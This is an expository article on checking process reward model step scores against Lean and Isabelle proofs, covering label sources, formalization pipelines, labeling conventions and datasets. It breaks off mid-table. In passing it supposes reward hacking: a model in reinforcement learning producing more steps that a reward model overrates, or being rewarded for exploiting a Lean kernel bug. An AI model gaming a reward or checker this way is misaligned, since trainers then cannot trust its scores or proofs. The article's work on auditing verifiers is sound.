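# Do learned step scores agree with machine-checked proofs? Auditing process reward models with proof assistants

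## What do a process reward model and a proof assistant each say about a reasoning step?

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that reads a written solution to a problem, usually in mathematics, and scores each step. A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Both are relevant to checking the long chains of reasoning written by large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. A chain can reach the right answer through a wrong step, so people who train these models want to know which steps are correct. They have millions of steps to check, far more than mathematicians could read.

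A PRM works directly on ordinary prose and takes little compute to run, but it learns its judgements from examples and can be wrong. A proof assistant very rarely accepts an invalid proof, but it can check only formal language, so a person or another model must first translate the step. An audit records a step's PRM score, formalizes the step, and tests whether the proof assistant accepts the result. The score predicts whatever the PRM's training labels recorded, and the proof assistant's acceptance of the formalized step does not by itself show that the original step is fine.

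### How a PRM scores a solution

A process reward model (PRM) maps a solution of *k* steps to *k* numbers between 0 and 1 (*VersaPRM*, 2025). The PRM is normally a language model. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned GPT-4 to predict, at the end of each step, whether a human would label that step positive. A step's score therefore depends on the problem and everything written so far, but not on later steps. Some newer PRMs write a short critique of the step before scoring it. In many of these, the score is the probability the model gives to "yes" rather than "no" after the critique, according to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025).

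The older alternative is an outcome reward model, which gives the whole solution one score and learns from whether the final answer was right. Its weakness is credit assignment, because most attempts at a hard problem contain an error, and labeling a twenty-step attempt "wrong" gives little information about which step introduced it.

PRMs have two main uses. In best-of-N selection, a language model samples N solutions to a problem and the PRM picks the one it scores highest. Lightman and colleagues sampled up to 1,860 solutions per problem on 500 held-out problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, and the PRM's pick had the right final answer 78.2% of the time. The other use is reinforcement learning. *Math-Shepherd* (Shao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gave the model the PRM's score as a reward after every step and trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO). Roughly, PPO raises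 the probability of text that received more reward than expected, lowers the probability of text that received less, and limits how far the model can move in one update. This raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small model, from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, compared with 31.3% when the reward came from an outcome model. Those accuracies are out of date, but PRMs are still used in both ways. Selection only requires the PRM to rank finished solutions, whereas in reinforcement learning, a model that finds a kind of step the PRM overrates will produce more of it.

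Ranking solutions requires a rule for combining each solution's step scores into one number. If a solution's four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, the minimum is 0.2, the product is about 0.15, the mean is about 0.73, and the last score is 0.9. The solution looks very poor under the minimum or the product, decent under the mean, and excellent under the last score.

Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores and interpreted the product as the probability that every step is correct. The minimum did nearly as well in their tests (77.6% against 78.2%), and they noted that the product slightly penalizes solutions with more steps. Shao and colleagues used the minimum. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found that the mean did marginally better but kept the minimum, reasoning that a single error invalidates a proof. *FunPRM* (2026), which scores computer code, uses the mean.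 *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) found that the last step's score alone did better than either the minimum or the product.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives a convincing explanation of why the best way to combine step scores into a solution score differs between PRMs. If each score is the chance that this particular step is correct, it makes sense to multiply the scores or take the lowest one. If each score is instead a forecast that the solution will end in the right answer, the last forecast already accounts for all the earlier steps, and multiplying the forecasts counts the same information several times. The paper's experiments fit this explanation, since the last score worked best for PRMs trained on forecasts of the final answer and worst for PRMs trained on human or model judgements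 of steps. The best aggregation rule is therefore a clue to what a PRM's scores mean. This is also a reason to audit step scores directly, since a solution score may reflect little besides the final line.

### Where the training labels come from

The PRM is trained on solutions in which every step is labeled. The labels usually come from human annotators, sampled continuations, or stronger models.

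The best-known human-labelled set is PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues released with their paper. It has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Annotators saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, and marked each step positive, neutral or negative. For most of the set, they stopped at the first negative step. The team mostly showed them "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which the current PRM rated highly although the final answer was wrong, because each was sure to contain a mistake the PRM had missed. Human labels are expensive, and people disagree about them. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the makers of another human-labelled set discarded 30% of their annotated solutions because agreement was too low.

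Shao and colleagues removed the annotators. To label a step, a language model (the "completer") writes *n* separate continuations from that point, and a script compares each final answer $a_i$ with the reference answer $a^*$. The label is the fraction that match:

$$q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[a_i = a^*]$$

This is a rollout label, where a rollout is one sampled continuation. Trainers can use the fraction as a soft label or round it to a hard label, which in *Math-Shepherd* is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. *Math-Shepherd* sampled eight continuations per step, so the number of rollouts grows with the number of steps. To reduce it, *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) replaced the step-by-step sweep with a binary search. The search starts rollouts from the middle of the solution, looks for the error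 in the second half if any of them succeeds and in the first half if none does, and repeats.

The remaining option is to ask a stronger language model whether each step is correct. Zhang and colleagues had a 72-billion-parameter model judge the steps of 860,000 solutions. Kamoi and colleagues object that this only distils what the stronger model can already do. The objection is fair, but it matters less if the aim is a small PRM that takes little compute to run.

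### What Lean checks

A user of Lean starts by writing a statement. Suppose a problem says that a positive number *x* satisfies *x*² = *x* + 6, and a solution claims that (*x* − 3)(*x* + 2) = 0. With Lean's mathematics library loaded, that step could look like this:

```lean
example (x : ℝ) (hpos : 0 < x) (h : x ^ 2 = x + 6) :
    (x - 3) * (x + 2) = 0 := by
  linear_combination h
```

The brackets on the first line hold the assumptions that *x* is a real number, that it is positive, and that it satisfies the equation. The last assumption is named `h`. The second line holds the claim. After `by` come tactics, small programs that build the proof. Lean keeps a proof state, which lists the open goals and the assumptions available for each. A tactic either replaces a goal with zero or more new goals or fails. The proof is complete when no goals remain. Here one tactic closes the only goal by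 showing that the claim is a rearrangement of `h`. If the solution had made a sign error and claimed (*x* + 3)(*x* − 2) = 0, the same tactic would have to prove 2*x* = 0, and it would fail.

The Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Proofs* explains that a tactic constructs a proof term, a complete record of the argument in Lean's underlying logic, and that a separate component called the kernel checks that term. The kernel is small and does nothing else. Users don't have to trust the tactics, because a bug in one may give them a confusing error message but cannot produce a false theorem.

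When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier theorems in the file and its imports. One way to overread this result is to miss the keyword `sorry`, which lets a user leave a proof blank. Lean treats the blank as an axiom, and a theorem can show its usual check marks while something it depends on is still blank. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* gives a one-line command that exposes the gap by listing the axioms behind a theorem. The same chapter groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately misleading code and recommends stricter checks for both.

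The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), traced this to a missing check in the kernel's code, not a flaw in the logic. His team pushed a fix within an hour of the bug report. Lean now ships with four additional kernels and a command that rechecks a proof with all of them (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). For a step of school or olympiad algebra this risk is remote, unless a model is trained in a way that could reward it for exploiting a kernel bug.

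For an audit, the most important gap is between the formal statement and the sentence it stands for. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) points out that an AI translator can change the meaning of an argument until Lean accepts it, and that Lean's acceptance then doesn't show whether the original prose was right. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, is more optimistic. It treats Lean's acceptance as an important signal, but says that AI-written code needs some tests before anyone relies on it. The two positions are compatible, because Lean's kernel checks the proof of the formal statement but does not check whether that statement matches the original sentence.

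A proof assistant's rejection of a step establishes less than its acceptance does, because a failed tactic shows only that this tactic found no proof, not that the step is wrong.

### Four properties of one step

People call a step "good" for several reasons that usually occur together. In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) sort the criteria in the literature into groundedness, validity, coherence and utility, and criticize researchers for using the terms loosely. A slightly different set of criteria is more convenient for comparing a PRM with a proof assistant: whether a step is true, justified by what precedes it, useful for reaching the answer, and clearly written.

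Suppose the solution to the problem above, whose answer is 3, has correctly reached *x*² − *x* − 6 = 0. Here are five ways it might continue.

| Next step | True | Justified | Useful | Clear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "So (*x* − 3)(*x* + 2) = 0." | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "The two roots add up to 1, so one of them is 3." | yes | no | yes | yes |
| "So (*x* + 3)(*x* − 2) = 0." | no | no | sometimes | yes |
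| "Squaring the original equation, *x*⁴ = (*x* + 6)²." | yes | yes | no | yes |
| "It splits, and the sign kills the other one, so 3." | yes | yes | yes | no |

The step about the roots is true but unjustified. The roots do add up to 1, and one of them is 3, but 5 and −4 also add up to 1, so the sum alone does not prove that 3 is a root.

The step with the sign error is invalid, but the solution can still reach the right answer. A continuation from that step gets *x* = −3 or *x* = 2 and keeps the positive value. It may then substitute 2 back into the equation and get 4 on one side and 8 on the other. Some continuations will then factor again and finish with 3. If three out of eight do so, the soft rollout label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1, "correct".

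The problem's assumptions determine *x* completely, so every true statement about *x* logically follows from them, including the one with the bad reason. A formal check that encodes only the conclusion, "3 is a root", will therefore pass the step, while a check that allows only the stated reason will reject it. Kamoi and colleagues give a small example of the stricter check. The givens are *A*, "*A* implies *B*" and "*B* implies *C*". A solution correctly derives *B*, then concludes *C* while citing *B* and "*A* implies *B*". *C* is true, but it does not follow from the cited premises, and an automatic solver confirms this by finding an assignment that makes those premises true and *C* false. A machine-checked label therefore shows whether a step is justified by the premises the translator put into the formal version.

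Human labels measure something close to validity, mixed with some usefulness and readability. Under the PRM800K rules, a step avoids a negative label only if it is correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and contains only computations that are easy to verify. To be labelled positive, it must also make progress. The squared equation in the table would be labelled neutral, and the garbled last row might well be labelled negative although its mathematics is sound. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a methods guide, recommends mechanical checks of validity over judgements of plausibility, and then names PRM800K as a resource for measuring step validity directly. That description overstates how closely the labels track validity.

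Rollout labels are designed to measure usefulness, since Shao and colleagues define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. The labels also depend on the model that completes the solution. A strong completer can reach the correct answer from a bad step, and a weak one can fail from a good step, so the same step can get different labels and the label is not a property of the step alone. Labels from stronger models are meant to measure validity, because those models are prompted to judge it, and the labels are as accurate as their judgments.

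Zhang and colleagues compared PRMs trained on human labels (PRM800K), a stronger model's judgements and rollout labels. They used ProcessBench, a human-annotated test in which a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The PRM trained on human labels scored 56.5 out of 100, the one trained on model judgements 46.5 and the one trained on rollout labels 40.1, although the last two had over three times as much training data. In best-of-8 selection, where only the final answer counts, the order reversed, with 64.9% for human labels, 65.3% for model judgements and 65.9% for rollouts. These gaps are small, and a plain majority vote (66.2%) beat all three. ProcessBench also relies on human judgement, which may favour a PRM trained on human labels. Still, a PRM can be better at picking right answers and worse at finding wrong steps. The two abilities can differ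 considerably on hard problems, because many solutions reach the right answer despite a mistake. Lee and Hockenmaier cite ProcessBench's finding that 51.8% of the solutions with a correct final answer in its olympiad-level portion contained an error.

Even a PRM trained on careful human labels can give a high score to a bad step. In an example from Lightman and colleagues, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the problem asks how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. The solution claims that there are five ways to exchange balls of the same colour, one per colour, and the PRM scored this step highly. There are actually ten, because after Alice's move Bob's bag holds two balls of that colour and he can return either one. A human found the mistake by reading the solution,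 but reading does not scale to the millions of steps that PRMs now score. A proof assistant might, if the translation into formal language can be trusted, and it could then be used to test whether a high step score means that the step is valid.

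## How is an informal step turned into something a proof assistant can check?

Before Lean can check a step like "So (*x* − 3)(*x* + 2) = 0", someone has to write down the assumptions and deductions that the sentence leaves out. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) explains that mathematicians omit trivial algebra and elementary deductions to keep a proof readable, and rarely repeat what kind of object each symbol stands for because the reader remembers it. A bare "*a* = *b*" could therefore be about numbers, sets or functions.

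Some researchers translate a solution into formal language after a model has finished it. Others have the model write the prose and the formal version side by side, or write only the formal version. All three methods produce steps marked correct or incorrect, but the meaning of those marks differs between methods.

### Translating a finished solution

*Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of the same name that checks solutions a language model has already written in ordinary prose. A model first splits the solution into steps. For each step, GPT-4o reads the problem, the earlier steps and the step itself, then writes a Lean theorem that would support the step if the theorem were true, leaving the proof blank. If the step rearranges an inequality, for example, the old inequality becomes a premise and the new one becomes the goal. GPT-4o may skip simple, intuitive steps,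 but the prompt requires it to formalize every numerical operation.

Lean then checks that the theorem is well formed, and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a model trained to write Lean proofs, tries to prove it. Each step ends in one of four states:

- **No check needed.** The step only repeats or summarizes something.
- **Formalization failed.** GPT-4o produced no valid Lean statement, perhaps because the step involves geometry or combinatorics, which are harder to express in Lean.
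- **Proved.** Lean accepted a proof of the statement.
- **Not proved.** The statement is well formed, but the prover found no proof.

In one of the paper's examples, a shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount, and the solution says that the original price was $36. The Lean theorem assumes that the sale price is 14.40 and that the sale price is 0.4 times the original price, and its goal is to show that the original price is 36. The proof is easy, but it relies on the 0.4, which the step doesn't mention. GPT-4o worked that number out from "60% off" and added it as a premise. A solver who had guessed $36 could have received the same theorem and proof. "Proved" in Safe therefore means that the claim follows from premises GPT-4o chose, using any proof the prover could find.

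"Not proved" is weaker evidence, since the step may be wrong, GPT-4o may have mistranslated it, or the prover may have run out of attempts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and do not reject a solution because of one unproved step. They feed the sequence of states, without any of the mathematics, into an LSTM, a small neural network for sequences, which outputs a single score between 0 and 1. They trained the LSTM on whether solutions reached the right final answer, so it uses the pattern of Lean's results to predict whether the final answer is right.

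Whether a step is proved gives some information about whether the solution reaches the right answer. In one run over 43,652 steps, GPT-4o turned about 71% into valid Lean statements, and the prover proved 81% of those. Of the proved steps, 56.7% were in solutions that reached the right answer, compared with 40.4% of the unproved ones. The 56.7% need not be near 100%, because a solution can contain many valid steps and still go wrong later.

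Formalizing and proving each step takes a lot of computation. Safe allows up to 3 formalization attempts and 16 proof attempts per step, and each attempt is a query to a language model. On average it used 1.02 formalization attempts and 6.97 proof attempts. Lowering the proof limit to 8 cut the latter average to 2.67, and the prover still proved over 80% of the statements. Liu and colleagues estimate that Safe needs four to eight times as many queries as a PRM.

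One test of the formal signal used best-of-5 selection on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with solutions from Llama 3.1 8B. A single solution was right 49.1% of the time. Selecting by the formal signal alone gave a right answer for 55.1% of problems, compared with 58.1% for the *Math-Shepherd* PRM alone and 60.0% for the formal signal combined with a PRM. No selection method could have exceeded 70.8%, because all five solutions were wrong for the remaining problems.

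For Llama 3.1, most of the last 1.9 points seem to come from combining any two different scorers rather than from Lean specifically. In the paper's ablation, ArmoRM, an outcome reward model with no formal component, also scored 55.1% alone, and combining it with the same PRM gave 59.6%. Safe's lead over that pair is about two problems out of 500. On solutions from DeepSeek-Math, Safe led the best such pair by more, 52.4% to 50.1%, so the formal signal may add something of its own.

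*HERMES* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reduces the ambiguity of a failed proof by trying to prove both the statement and its negation. Suppose a solution makes the sign error (*x* + 3)(*x* − 2) = 0. A prover that only looks for a proof will find none, but one that also tries the negation can show that *x* = 3 satisfies all the premises and makes the product 6. HERMES therefore records "counter-proof found" separately from "verification failed". It also translates each Lean statement back into English and has a language model compare the result with the original step.

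HERMES checks steps while the model is still writing its solution, and only the steps that matter most for the result. It stores only the steps Lean has proved, and provides up to three relevant ones as premises when it formalizes a later step.

*StepProof* (Hu, Grechuk and colleagues, 2025) uses Isabelle and treats every sentence as a claim to verify. If a sentence fails, the user can retract it and try again without losing the earlier steps, or assume it for now and carry on. The results show how much a translator can affect the outcome. The reference solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, are supposed to be correct, yet the system fully verified only 6.1% of them in one attempt and 27.9% with up to ten retries per failed step. The translator was Llama 3 8B, which is very weak by current standards. On 100 number-theory problems, small manual edits to the wording of the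 solutions raised the share fully verified from 6% to 12%.

*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (Zhou and Zhang, 2025) describes a system that translates solutions into SimpleMath, an easier target language that is closer to ordinary mathematical writing. In the paper's tests, a baseline that translated whole solutions into Coq, another proof assistant, judged at most 6.8% of solutions correctly. The SimpleMath system records which earlier statements each conclusion depends on, rarely more than four, and checks the conclusion against those statements alone. The checker is a language model that can call an algebra program and a logic solver, so its label is a model's judgement supported by computation rather than a proof assistant's result.

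### Writing the prose and the Lean together

When an informal step is translated after it is written, there is always some doubt about whether the formal statement matches the sentence. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce that doubt by having one model write both. The model, usually Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, receives a theorem and writes a proof in numbered steps, each pairing a sentence of ordinary mathematics with the Lean code that carries it out. The prompt tells the model to match sentences and code one to one and not to hide the main argument inside one powerful automated tactic. If Lean rejects a line, the error then corresponds to a particular sentence.

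The model gets no feedback from Lean because Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues want training data that contains mistakes. Error messages help a model write working Lean code, but a model that saw them would repair its mistakes or give up, and the genuine errors would disappear from the data. They could have told the model to make mistakes, but Kamoi and colleagues note that planted errors tend to look artificial. In LeanPRM the model always tries to prove the theorem, and many theorems are hard enough that it fails.

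Without feedback, though, the model can't fix its typos either, and Lean rejects a line with a missing bracket just as it rejects a false claim. After Lean has run, a second model call therefore reads the proof and Lean's output and returns one of four verdicts:

- **Correct.** The proof compiled and the prose matches it.
- **Reasoning error.** The mathematics is false, unjustified or incomplete. The model names the first failing step and the type of error.
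- **Repair.** The mathematics is sound but the code has a mechanical fault, such as a renamed library theorem. The model gets one chance to patch it without changing the argument, and Lean checks the patched proof.
- **Discard.** The theorem is ill-posed, the output is malformed, or the prose and the Lean describe different mathematics.

LeanPRM uses Lean to detect a failure and a language model to judge whether the mathematics is at fault. Its negative labels are therefore only partly machine-checked, and some are wrong.

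One proof from the dataset shows where the labels land. The theorem says that for every *k* ≥ 2 there are arbitrarily large numbers *n* that divide the sum of the *k*-th powers of their own divisors. The attempted proof goes like this:

1. Fix any bound *N*.
2. Try *n* = 1.
3. It remains to show that 1 is greater than *N* and that 1 divides the sum.
4. Show that 1 is greater than *N*.
5. Show that 1 divides the sum.

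Lean rejects step 4, though a human annotator might well have marked step 2, where the bad idea came in. Step 2 only introduces a candidate to try, which isn't a claim, so Lean has nothing to reject until the proof has to establish something about that candidate. LeanPRM labels every step after the first failure incorrect, including step 5, even though 1 does divide the sum.

If a proof stops before reaching its conclusion, LeanPRM labels the last step incorrect. In one such proof, the last step only introduces *S* as a name for the sum of some numbers. That step has no error and is labeled incorrect only because the proof is unfinished.

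Joint writing should also bring LeanPRM's labels closer to measuring whether a step is justified, while Safe's are closer to measuring whether its claim is true. The earlier quadratic example had an unjustified step, "The two roots add up to 1, so one of them is 3." Safe could easily pass it, since it accepts any proof that 3 is a root. LeanPRM requires a Lean line that makes the same argument as the sentence, so the proof should fail because the line has to derive the root from the sum. If the model instead wrote a line that checks the root directly, the second model should detect the mismatch and discard the proof.

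However, LeanPRM can label only proofs written this way, which read a little strangely because each sentence has to follow a line of code. An auditor who wants to test a PRM on the solutions chatbots ordinarily write still has to translate them.

*LeanTutor* (2025) describes a system that formalizes students' proofs one step at a time, appending each step to the Lean proof so far. An unfinished proof always leaves open goals in Lean, so the system accepts a step if the only error is unsolved goals. It attributes any other error to the student and stops, even though the translation may be wrong.

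### Reasoning that is formal from the start

Kamoi and colleagues have a language model write its whole solution in a formal language, so they don't need to translate the steps. Their method, FoVer, then uses Z3 or Isabelle to label the steps.

FoVer checks a step with Z3, a solver that looks for a way to make a set of formulas all true at once. It gives Z3 the step's premises and the negation of its conclusion. If Z3 finds no way to satisfy them all, the step is correct, because a conclusion follows from its premises exactly when the premises and the negated conclusion cannot all be true.

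Take the example from the previous section, where the givens are *A* → *B*, *B* → *C* and *A*, and the goal is *C*. Step 1 concludes *B* from *A* → *B* and *A*. Since *A* → *B* means "not *A*, or *B*", Z3 receives

$$(\neg A \lor B) \land A \land \neg B$$

*A* has to be true, so the first bracket requires *B* to be true, but the last term requires it to be false. The formula is unsatisfiable and the step is correct. Step 2 concludes *C* from *B* and *A* → *B*. It has left out the premise it needed, *B* → *C*, so Z3 receives

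$$B \land (\neg A \lor B) \land \neg C$$

Setting *A* and *B* to true and *C* to false satisfies the formula, so the step is incorrect. If the step had cited *B* → *C*, the formula would have contained ¬*B* ∨ *C*. This contradicts *B* and ¬*C*, so the step would have passed.

The negative label here is as trustworthy as the positive one, because Z3 has found a case in which the premises hold and the conclusion doesn't. A failed Lean tactic provides no such case. However, Z3 can find such cases reliably only for fairly simple kinds of logic.

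For word problems, FoVer uses Isabelle. A small language model translates the problem into a formal statement and then writes a formal proof of the answer. Isabelle normally stops at the first error, leaving later steps unchecked. Kamoi and colleagues therefore run it once per step, at about three seconds per run, and replace the proofs of all the other steps with `sorry`, a keyword that makes Isabelle accept a step without proof. Each run checks one step, assuming the others are correct.

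They use the same trick to find syntax errors. If Isabelle still reports an error when *every* proof is `sorry`, the problem must be in how the model wrote the statements, and they discard the solution. This is cleaner than using a second model to sort the errors, as LeanPRM does. But it would miss a fault in the proof command itself, because `sorry` replaces the command, and that fault would later look like a reasoning error.

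FoVer's labels don't require translating individual steps, but they apply to formal text, and the PRM trained on them will have to score steps written in prose.

Lu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Process-Driven Autoformalization in Lean 4*, also label formal text, but they use the labels to train a verifier that judges translations into Lean. They built their dataset, FormL4, mostly by having a language model put theorems from Lean's mathematics library into ordinary language. They train models to translate such text back into Lean and compile the result. They label the lines of the Lean proof before the first compiler error "correct" and the rest "incorrect".

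The proofs are included because a mistranslated theorem may still be well-formed Lean, but its proof will probably fail. Since the original theorems were sound, a failed proof is evidence that the translation is wrong. In Safe, the same kind of failure is treated as evidence that the step is wrong. Lean's output can't show which of the two is at fault, and someone auditing a PRM on new solutions has no prior reason to trust either the step or its translation.

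### Labelling the steps after an error

LeanPRM and FormL4 follow the *first-error convention*, under which the first failing step and every later step count as incorrect. FoVer follows the *independent-step convention*, which checks each step on the assumption that the other steps are correct. HERMES suggests another possibility, which is to allow only proved claims as premises.

Here is how these rules would label a five-step solution to the earlier problem, in which *x* is positive and *x*² = *x* + 6.

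| Step | First-error | Independent-step | Only proved claims as premises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. "*x*² − *x* − 6 = 0." | correct | correct | correct |
| 2. "So (*x* + 3)(*x* − 2) = 0." | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| 3. "So *x* = −3 or *x* = 2." | incorrect | correct | incorrect |
| 4. "*x* is positive, so *x* = 2." | incorrect | correct | incorrect |
| 5. "Also, *x*² = *x* + 6, so *x*² is greater than 6." | incorrect | correct | correct |

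Step 2 has the sign error. Steps 3 and 4 follow correctly from step 2, but their conclusions are false. Step 5 needs only the original equation and the fact that *x* is positive, so the error doesn't affect it.

LeanPRM's instructions to its verifier justify the first-error convention by saying that later steps depend on an invalid proof state. That is true of steps 3 and 4 but not of step 5. The independent-step convention doesn't mark step 5 wrong for an error it doesn't depend on, but it also passes "*x* = 2", which is false. A tutor who wants to find each separate mistake would prefer independent labels, while someone who wants to know how much of a proof is reliable may prefer first-error labels.

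For an audit, the choice of labeling convention can matter more than the quality of the PRM. Suppose a PRM flags only step 2, which is correct if each step is judged by whether it follows from the assumptions and the earlier steps. Its disagreement rate is 0% against the independent-step labels and 60% against the first-error labels. A disagreement rate over all steps is therefore hard to interpret unless the PRM and the checker use the same convention.

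The simplest solution is to stop counting at the first error. All three columns in the table agree on steps 1 and 2, and they will generally agree up to the first error. Kamoi and colleagues do this when they test their PRMs on ProcessBench, because its annotators marked only the earliest error in each solution. The drawback is that the comparison ignores any separate mistakes later in the solution.

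Checking steps independently can also let a wrong step pass if an earlier error contradicts the problem. When the checker tests step 5, it may assume both *x* = 2 (from step 4) and *x*² = *x* + 6 (from the problem). Together these imply 4 = 8, and anything follows from a contradiction, so a strong enough prover could pass *any* fifth step, including "*x* = 100". FoVer's Isabelle proofs mostly use simple commands, which makes this less likely, but it is a real danger for a system like Safe, where a prover searches freely. Giving the checker only the premises that a step uses, as Zhou and Zhang do, would remove many of these contradictions.

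A proof can also be invalid even though every step passes. In an example from Kamoi and colleagues, the givens are *B*, *B* → *C* and *C* → *A*, and the goal is *A*. The solution derives *C*, then assumes *A* and concludes *A*. Each step is valid by itself, but the solution has assumed what it was supposed to prove. A check of the whole proof would catch this, because the conclusion still depends on that assumption. FoVer's training data avoids the problem by leaving out logic problems that need temporary assumptions. Kamoi and colleagues suggest checking both the individual steps and the whole proof if such problems are included.

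## Which datasets pair informal mathematics with formal statements, and how faithful are they?

To audit a PRM, researchers need prose solutions split into steps, with a formal version of each step. Most datasets that pair informal and formal mathematics give each problem in words and in Lean, without solution steps, because their makers wanted to train or test theorem provers. A few recent datasets formalize individual steps. In both kinds, a person or a model matched the formal text to the informal text, and several audits from 2026 found that the two often differ in meaning.

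### What each dataset contains

ProofNet pairs 371 undergraduate problems, in subjects such as analysis, algebra and topology, with Lean statements. miniF2F does this for 488 olympiad-style problems. Researchers mainly use both to test theorem provers, which receive the Lean statement and must prove it. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audits seven versions of miniF2F and four other benchmarks, and criticizes papers for often not specifying which version they used.

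Lean Workbook and NuminaMath-LEAN are larger collections of problems with Lean statements, and Herald adds natural-language descriptions to existing Lean theorems. Checking large collections by hand takes a lot of work, so Lean Workbook and Herald were checked by having models translate the Lean back into prose and comparing the result with the original. *FormalRx* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) warns that this can hide errors, because the translation back into prose may correct a mistake in the Lean.

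None of these datasets is enough on its own to audit a PRM, because they contain no steps for it to score. Adding a formal proof of the theorem doesn't help much, since the proof may use a completely different argument from the prose solution. The datasets also consist mostly of theorems that are meant to be true, so they contain few mistakes for a PRM to catch. They are still useful as sources of theorems. LeanPRM, the dataset of jointly written prose and Lean, includes 5,312 theorems from NuminaMath-LEAN and 5,071 from Lean Workbook.

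FormalStep pairs individual solution steps with Lean statements. It contains the 30,809 valid statements that Liu and colleagues obtained while testing Safe, and 81.2% of them were proved. The steps come from Llama 3.1's solutions to 500 problems in the MATH training set. Number theory (11,515 statements) and combinatorics (9,414) dominate, while geometry has only 873 statements and the lowest proof rate, 72.3%. FormalStep leaves out steps that got no valid Lean statement, so an audit based on it would mostly cover mathematics that is easy to write in Lean. It also has no independent labels for whether steps are valid, so an auditor would have to work out why each of the 5,792 unproved statements remained unproved.

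LeanPRM does have a label on every step, 152,005 of them across 10,634 proofs. The dataset counts 6,370 of the proofs as correct and 4,264 as incorrect, but the two groups come from different places:

| Source of the theorem | Correct proofs | Incorrect proofs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NuminaMath-LEAN | 1,334 | 3,978 |
| Lean Workbook | 4,787 | 284 |
| Other sources | 249 | 2 |

A verifier could get 85% of the verdicts right from the source alone, by calling every NuminaMath-LEAN proof incorrect and every other proof correct. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues counter this in training by repeating proofs from the smaller group until correct and incorrect proofs are balanced within each source. An auditor who uses the dataset should do something similar, or at least report results separately for each source.

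LeanPRM avoids one translation problem because the model writes its prose from the Lean theorem. Even if NuminaMath-LEAN mistranslated the original competition problem, the prose and the Lean in LeanPRM are about the same theorem. Only language models, however, have checked whether each sentence matches its line of Lean. In a blind audit, Claude Opus 5 disputed one of the 52 proofs labelled correct. The Lean check also has a small gap, because Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not filter the generated code for `sorry` and similar placeholders, or for `native_decide`, a command that relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. At least one of these appears in 605 proofs, though a text search found an explicit `sorry` in only one proof labelled correct.

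Kamoi and colleagues built the FoVer-40K training set with Z3 and Isabelle. It also labels each step, but the steps are formal, so it contains no ordinary prose for testing a PRM.

*FaithSieve* (2026) introduces two sets of proofs written by GPT-4o, covering 350 olympiad-style problems and 200 university-level ones. Experts marked each proof as correct or identified its first wrong step. An auditor could formalize these steps and compare the verdicts of a PRM, Lean and the experts on the same proofs. However, GPT-4o is an old model, and its mistakes may be easier to spot than those of current models.

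| Dataset | Unit | Size | Source of the prose | Formal tool | Who checked it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProofNet | statement | 371 | undergraduate textbooks | Lean | people, in later corrected versions |
| miniF2F | statement | 488 | school competitions | Lean | people, in a later corrected version |
| FormalStep | step | 30,809 | Llama 3.1 solutions | Lean | GPT-4o-mini |
| LeanPRM | labelled step | 152,005 steps in 10,634 proofs | Claude proof attempts | Lean | language models |
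| *FaithSieve* sets | proof with its first error marked | 550 problems | GPT-4o proofs | none needed for the labels | experts |

### How a formal statement can compile and still be wrong

A small change in translation can turn a false step into a provable statement. Take the sign error from the earlier quadratic example, where *x* is positive, *x*² = *x* + 6, and a solution claims that (*x* + 3)(*x* − 2) = 0. A faithful translation of that step is false, but a translator could instead write this:

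```lean
example : ∃ x : ℝ, (x + 3) * (x - 2) = 0 := ⟨2, by norm_num⟩
```

This means that *some* real number makes the product zero. The translator has replaced a claim about the particular *x* in the problem with a claim that such a number exists. Lean accepts a proof that uses the number 2, so the wrong step passes.

The next table adds two other common mistakes. All three formal statements compile.

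| Step in the solution | Meaning of the formal statement | What goes wrong | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "So (*x* + 3)(*x* − 2) = 0." (invalid) | Some real *x* satisfies (*x* + 3)(*x* − 2) = 0. | wrong quantifier | provable |
| "So (*x* + 3)(*x* − 2) = 0." (invalid) | If *x* is positive, *x* is negative and *x*² = *x* + 6, then (*x* + 3)(*x* − 2) = 0. | impossible hypothesis | provable |
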